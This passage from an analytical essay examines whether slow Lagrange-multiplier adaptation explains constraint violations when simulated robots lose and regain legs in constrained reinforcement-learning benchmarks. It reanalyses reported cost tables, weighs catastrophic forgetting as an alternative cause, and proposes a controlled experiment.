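The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation of these violations, which is that the policy violates its constraints if λ reacts too slowly. After a dynamics shift, this explanation holds only if the shift raises λ*, λ takes a long time to follow, and the policy would have complied sooner with the right λ. Coursey and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments, training constrained agents while their robots broke down and recovered. They reported neither λ nor λ*, so their results test these conditions only indirectly.

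### Robots that lose and regain legs

The cheetah starts intact. Over the next seven million steps, it loses its back leg, recovers, loses its front leg, regains it but loses the back leg, recovers, loses its front leg again and recovers. A four-legged robot called Ant goes through the same sequence, except that it loses both front or both back legs at a time. Its speed limit is 2.6222 metres per second. The cost limit is 25 throughout. Coursey and colleagues trained each algorithm five times. They tuned PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID only on the intact robot, partly to save computing time and partly because a designer cannot foresee every kind of damage.

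These shifts are deliberately severe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study of the same robots, found that a single policy could handle every condition after milder changes, such as a different mass or friction.

The PID controller lowered the average total cost on the cheetah by 31%, from 831 with PPO-Lag to 577 with CPPO-PID, and on the ant by 21%, from 1,010 to 801. But the runs varied widely, with standard deviations on the cheetah of 453 for PPO-Lag and 281 for CPPO-PID.

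These totals probably add up the average episode cost at each training update. If an update takes 20,000 steps, a common setting, each visit contains 50 updates, and an agent exactly at its limit scores 1,250. The paper defines the totals as sums over training time steps, averaged over the visits to each condition, but that can't be literally true. An agent that speeds on 2.5% of its steps, as the limit allows, would then score 25,000 in a million steps, yet in the earlier study an agent that ignored the speed limit completely scored 25,044 on the intact cheetah.

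The totals for each condition are more informative than the averages. PPO has no penalty, Safe EWC has a fixed penalty, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) enforces the limit without a stored multiplier.

| Robot | PPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, intact | 20,007 | 1,611 | 1,075 | 832 | 433 |
| Cheetah, no front leg | 903 | 77 | 119 | 39 | 359 |
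| Cheetah, no back leg | 1,196 | 803 | 536 | 615 | 387 |
| Ant, intact | 14,360 | 1,019 | 842 | 874 | 363 |
| Ant, no front legs | 7,807 | 1,072 | 970 | 872 | 316 |
| Ant, no back legs | 5,376 | 938 | 590 | 914 | 259 |

The comparison of the two multiplier rules is cleanest on the cheetah, where PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID used the same network size and batch size. On the ant, the PID agent's network was twice as wide. On the intact cheetah, CPPO-PID's total was 537 lower at almost the same final return (2,311 against 2,328). This difference in totals is less than twice its standard error, and detecting it reliably would take about 14 runs per algorithm. The paper does not list the PID gains, so the proportional term's contribution is also unclear.

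Settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. CPO's total on the cheetah without its front leg was 630 in the earlier study and 39 in the later one.

None of these totals isolates the violation after a shift. A short spike and a slight excess throughout a phase can give the same total, and a cautious start can cancel a later violation in the sum. The totals for the intact robot also include the first phase, when the agent learns from scratch. The cost curves from training are more direct evidence. Coursey and colleagues compare these curves for CPO, Safe EWC and a method that ignores cost, and report that violations increased at the start of new phases in all three.

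### The coffee mug tasks

In a third benchmark, a robot arm has to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way. Each task lasts 2 million steps, and the sequence runs twice. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step. The reward function changes with the task, so switching tasks changes more than the dynamics.

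| Algorithm | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 |

The PID controller had the lowest cost, but it hardly ever completed a task. Its advantage over PPO-Lag came almost entirely from the button task, where its total cost was 4,843 and PPO-Lag's was 121,709. PPO-Lag's standard deviation on that task was larger than its mean, so one or two bad runs may explain most of the gap. On the drawer task, the PID controller had a higher cost than PPO-Lag, at 25,540 against 14,895.

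The cost limit may explain why both methods did so badly. Coursey and colleagues set it to 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable, but the multiplier rules compare the limit with the cost of a whole 500-step episode. A single step at 25 degrees therefore uses up the entire limit, and the average tilt may not exceed 0.05 degrees. If updates again take 20,000 steps, even CPPO-PID's total is about seven times what this limit allows. λ may therefore have kept rising for much of the training, as it does for the drone in the storm, until the penalty outweighed the task. If so, the results do not show how quickly λ reaches a new λ*.

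### Repair raises λ*, damage probably does not

Under PPO without any penalty, the cheetah scored 903 with its front leg missing and 1,196 with its back leg missing, both below the 1,250 that the limit allows. As Coursey and colleagues point out, a poor policy seldom breaks a speed limit. The limit therefore hardly constrains a damaged cheetah, and λ* is probably close to zero. The intact cheetah scored 20,007, so λ* must be well above zero there.

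Only three of the cheetah's seven shifts, the repairs, clearly raise λ*. PPO-Lag did have its highest total violation on the intact cheetah, and the PID controller reduced the total most there. Multiplier lag could explain both results, but so could policy lag, since any delay leads to more violation on a robot that can run fast.

The ant results are harder to interpret. PPO exceeded the limit in all three conditions, so λ* is positive in each, but the totals are not enough to determine how much λ* changes.

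### How far λ can move in one phase

On the cheetah, PPO-Lag's multiplier had a learning rate of 0.034. If the program updates λ with Adam, as SafePO does, λ moves by about 0.034 per update, or 1.7 over the 50 updates of a phase. A rise of 2, as in the toy model, would take longer than a phase, so the multiplier could lag for the whole time between a repair and the next breakdown.

Whether this happened depends on the size of λ*, which nobody measured. PPO-Lag's low cost on the cheetah without its front leg doesn't show that a λ left over from the intact phase was still restraining the robot, because CPO's cost was even lower and CPO carries no λ from one phase to the next. The costs were 903 for PPO, 77 for PPO-Lag and 39 for CPO. A policy that was already slow before the damage may have stayed slow.

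### How much a perfect multiplier would help

In the toy model, the lag can be removed by setting λ to its new optimal value at the moment of the shift and holding it there. As before, the shift raises λ* from 1.5 to 3.5, the cost starts 20 above its limit, and K_I is 0.01. With λ held at 3.5, the excess cost shrinks by a fraction ρ at each update, so the remaining violation adds up to 20/ρ.

With a slow policy (ρ = 0.1), removing the lag reduces the gross violation from about 284 under dual ascent to 200, a drop of only 30%. With a fast policy (ρ = 0.5), it reduces the gross violation from 200 to 40, a drop of 80%. The same multiplier rule can therefore be a minor cause of the violation or the main one, depending on how fast the policy learns.

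How much of the violation the lag appears to cause also depends on the measure and the comparison. For the slow policy, the net violation is 200 with or without the lag, so the lag makes no difference by that measure. When the multiplier is warm-started at 3.5 and dual ascent continues from there, the gross violation is 145, so the lag appears to cause about half of the violation instead of 30%.

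In the model, a higher λ always lowers the cost eventually, but real agents are less predictable. Kwon and colleagues tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on trained agents with frozen parameters. In the two navigation tasks, the violation rate did not fall steadily as λ rose, and in CarGoal it could even increase within the range they considered usable. This may be because their penalty covers only immediate cost.

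### Violations without a stored multiplier

CPO can show whether a slow multiplier is necessary for violations after a change in dynamics, because it doesn't carry λ over from one update to the next. At each update, it recalculates the balance between reward and cost and looks for the most rewarding policy that is close to the current one and has an estimated cost within the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO was the first general-purpose algorithm with guarantees that each policy update is safe.

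CPO's cost spiked when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. So a spike can occur without a slow multiplier. CPO has other sources of delay, since its cost critic may be out of date and it can change the policy only a little at a time.

The size of CPO's spike can't be used to estimate how large PPO-Lag's would be without multiplier lag. CPO completed 85% of the arm tasks, so its arm often had to reach past the mug, while PPO-Lag's agents rarely finished and may have stayed away from it. Coursey and colleagues report that the other constrained methods did not lose their safe behaviour as drastically as CPO. On the cheetah, CPO's average total was 496, well below PPO-Lag's 831. Multiplier lag could explain this gap, but CPO also uses a different policy update and had a network four times as wide.

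Safe EWC removes the multiplier more simply, by subtracting a constant 5 from the reward for each unit of cost. Coursey and colleagues chose this number in the earlier study by dividing the highest reward of an unconstrained agent by its highest cost. Safe EWC also uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the network parameters that mattered most in earlier phases, to help the agent retain what it learned.

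Safe EWC's average total was 393 on the cheetah and 312 on the ant, lower than that of PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID or CPO. Safe EWC has no cost limit and is trained to avoid speeding, while the other three are allowed a cost of up to 25, so they would have higher totals even if the robot never broke down. The lower totals therefore don't prove that a fixed penalty handles shifts better.

The penalty is also very large for this task. The cheetah earns about 1 extra point of reward per step for each additional metre per second. At a penalty of 5, speeding earns more reward than it loses only above about 8.2 metres per second. In the earlier study, the fastest agents averaged less than 5 points per step on the intact cheetah, so the penalty was probably above λ* in every phase. Violations still increased at the start of new phases, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that something other than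 multiplier lag contributes. Lag can't have caused this increase, because the penalty was constant and high enough.

A penalty that works for the cheetah can be far too strong for other tasks. In the arm tasks, a penalty of 5 points per degree of tilt subtracts 450 points at every step while a mug is on its side. This may be why Safe EWC completed only 14% of these tasks.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

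Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO's spikes are a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Training while the cheetah limps may overwrite whatever kept it below its speed limit when it was intact. After repair, it would violate the limit even with the right λ.

Some of the evidence supports this. Safe EWC, which protects old skills, had no such spikes in the arm tasks. In the earlier study, its cost on the intact cheetah started higher than CPO's but was lower by the fourth visit, as expected if it retained more each time.

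However, CPO's cost also spiked the first time the arm was given the button task. The network's parameters are the same immediately after the switch as before it, so the agent has not yet forgotten anything. Its old behaviour does not suit the new task. Forgetting could explain a rise that develops later in training, or an additional rise when a task returns.

Measured forgetting does not track cost either. Coursey and colleagues measure how much reward an agent loses between leaving a task and returning to it, relative to the range of its rewards. On the cheetah, CPO forgot about twice as much as PPO-Lag (0.588 against 0.284) but had the lower total cost. On the ant, PPO-Lag forgot almost nothing (0.001) but had the higher cost. This measure may miss the kind of forgetting that raises cost, because an agent that has forgotten how to run fast loses reward and becomes safer. Measuring how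 much *cost* rises on return would be more useful.

Adding the parts of Safe EWC one at a time gives a clearer result. On the cheetah, plain PPO had a total cost of 7,368. Adding EWC lowered it to 6,423, and giving more protection to parameters associated with low cost lowered it to 6,294. Adding the penalty of 5 to PPO with EWC lowered it to 393, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The comparison doesn't include PPO with the same penalty but without EWC, which would show whether EWC helps once the penalty is applied.

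Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty directly to the training loss, and concluded that it was too weak there. But this variant's reward, forgetting and cost figures match those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. The recorded costs in a batch do not depend on the policy's current parameters, so the added term probably had no gradient and therefore no effect on training.

A record of λ would help to distinguish forgetting from a rise in λ*. Suppose λ* does not change in the toy model, but forgetting pushes the cost 20 above its limit. With the slow policy, dual ascent raises λ by about 1.2 over 12 updates and later brings it back to where it started. This movement reduces the gross violation to 145, compared with 200 if λ stays fixed. If the shift has raised λ*, λ instead settles at a higher value. The difference appears only after training settles, which may take longer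 than a phase of a million steps.

### Studies that come closer to isolating λ

Kwon and colleagues compared different multiplier rules on the same trained network, because separately trained agents can differ for reasons unrelated to λ. In their Ant task, two sets of networks trained on the same data with the same policy objective had average costs of 5.55 and 3.54 without a multiplier. Switching on the adaptive multiplier in the second set raised its average cost to 4.08. The difference between the sets was almost four times the effect of the multiplier, even though each average covered three training runs. A comparison of PPO-Lag with CPPO-PID over five separate runs each is also vulnerable to differences unrelated to λ.

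Kwon and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive multipliers. In CarGoal, the fixed λ was 0.3, while the adaptive one typically peaked at 2.5 or more on the training tasks. The adaptive rule led to fewer violations, but the larger penalty alone could explain this. They acknowledge that they did not test a fixed multiplier of the same average size. Their test tasks also kept the same dynamics throughout a deployment.

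In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) changed the environment midway through training and then updated parts of the agent separately. Their agent crosses a small maze and incurs a cost for each step in a forbidden zone. To predict future cost, a network first estimates which features of the maze the agent will encounter from now on (the successor features), and a set of weights then converts these features into cost. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost.

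Researchers trained an agent in a maze with one forbidden zone, then changed the zone's shape. They retrained the reward and cost weights first, then λ alone, and finally the whole agent, testing it after each stage. When the new zone was a larger square, the agent quickly adapted its route after the weights were retrained, before λ had changed. When the forbidden and permitted areas were swapped, the new weights generally helped too, while the later updates to λ and the full network had mixed effects. This suggests that a correct estimate of cost can matter more than a new λ. But λ was always retrained after the weights, so the experiment does not show what a new λ would have achieved with the old weights.

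In the maze, the cost function changed while the rules of movement stayed the same, so the agent's weights became outdated. If a robot lost a leg, the weights would remain correct, because speeding would cost the same as before, but the successor features would become outdated. These come from a large network that takes longer to retrain, so the quick recovery in the maze may not carry over to a change in dynamics.

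### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would change λ and nothing else, after a real change in dynamics. The cheetah benchmark is well suited to this, because the experimenter knows when each shift happens. It could work as follows:

1. Train PPO-Lag on a damaged cheetah until its cost and λ settle. Save the policy, the critics, λ and the state of the optimisers.
2. Find the new λ* by training other agents on the repaired cheetah at a range of constant multipliers, as Spoor and colleagues did in unchanging environments. Reward and cost must have the same scaling as in the main run.
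3. Repair the leg and continue training from three copies of the saved agent. In one copy, update λ as usual. In another, set λ to the new λ* and hold it there. In the last, freeze λ at its old value.
4. In all three copies, record the cost of every episode, the return, λ and the error of the cost critic on fresh test episodes.

The copy with frozen λ shows whether the shift raised λ*. If its cost returns to the limit, a higher penalty wasn't needed and something else caused the violation. Multiplier lag accounts for the difference in violation between the copy with normal updates and the copy with the correct λ. Any violation that remains with the correct λ comes from the policy, the critics or forgetting.

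The toy model gives an idea of what to expect. These are its gross violations over the first 50 updates, with the same settings as before:

| λ after the shift | Slow policy (ρ = 0.1) | Fast policy (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the old value | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Updated by dual ascent | 267 | 200 |
| Set to the new λ* and held | 199 | 40 |

Two more copies could separate the remaining causes. One would retrain the critics on data from the repaired robot before the policy resumes learning, to remove the effect of stale critics. The other would restore the policy saved at the end of the previous intact phase but keep the old λ. If the cost then starts within the limit, the agent had lost the ability to run safely. If the cost later climbs above the limit, the penalty is too low to keep the restored policy safe.

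All copies share the same history, so much of the variation between training runs cancels out and fewer runs are needed. The experiment would also take little computing time. Coursey and colleagues ran all eight cheetah phases in four to six hours on an ordinary processor, so training a copy for one more phase would take less than an hour. Twenty saved agents with three copies each would take 30 to 45 hours, plus the time to train the saved agents and find λ*.
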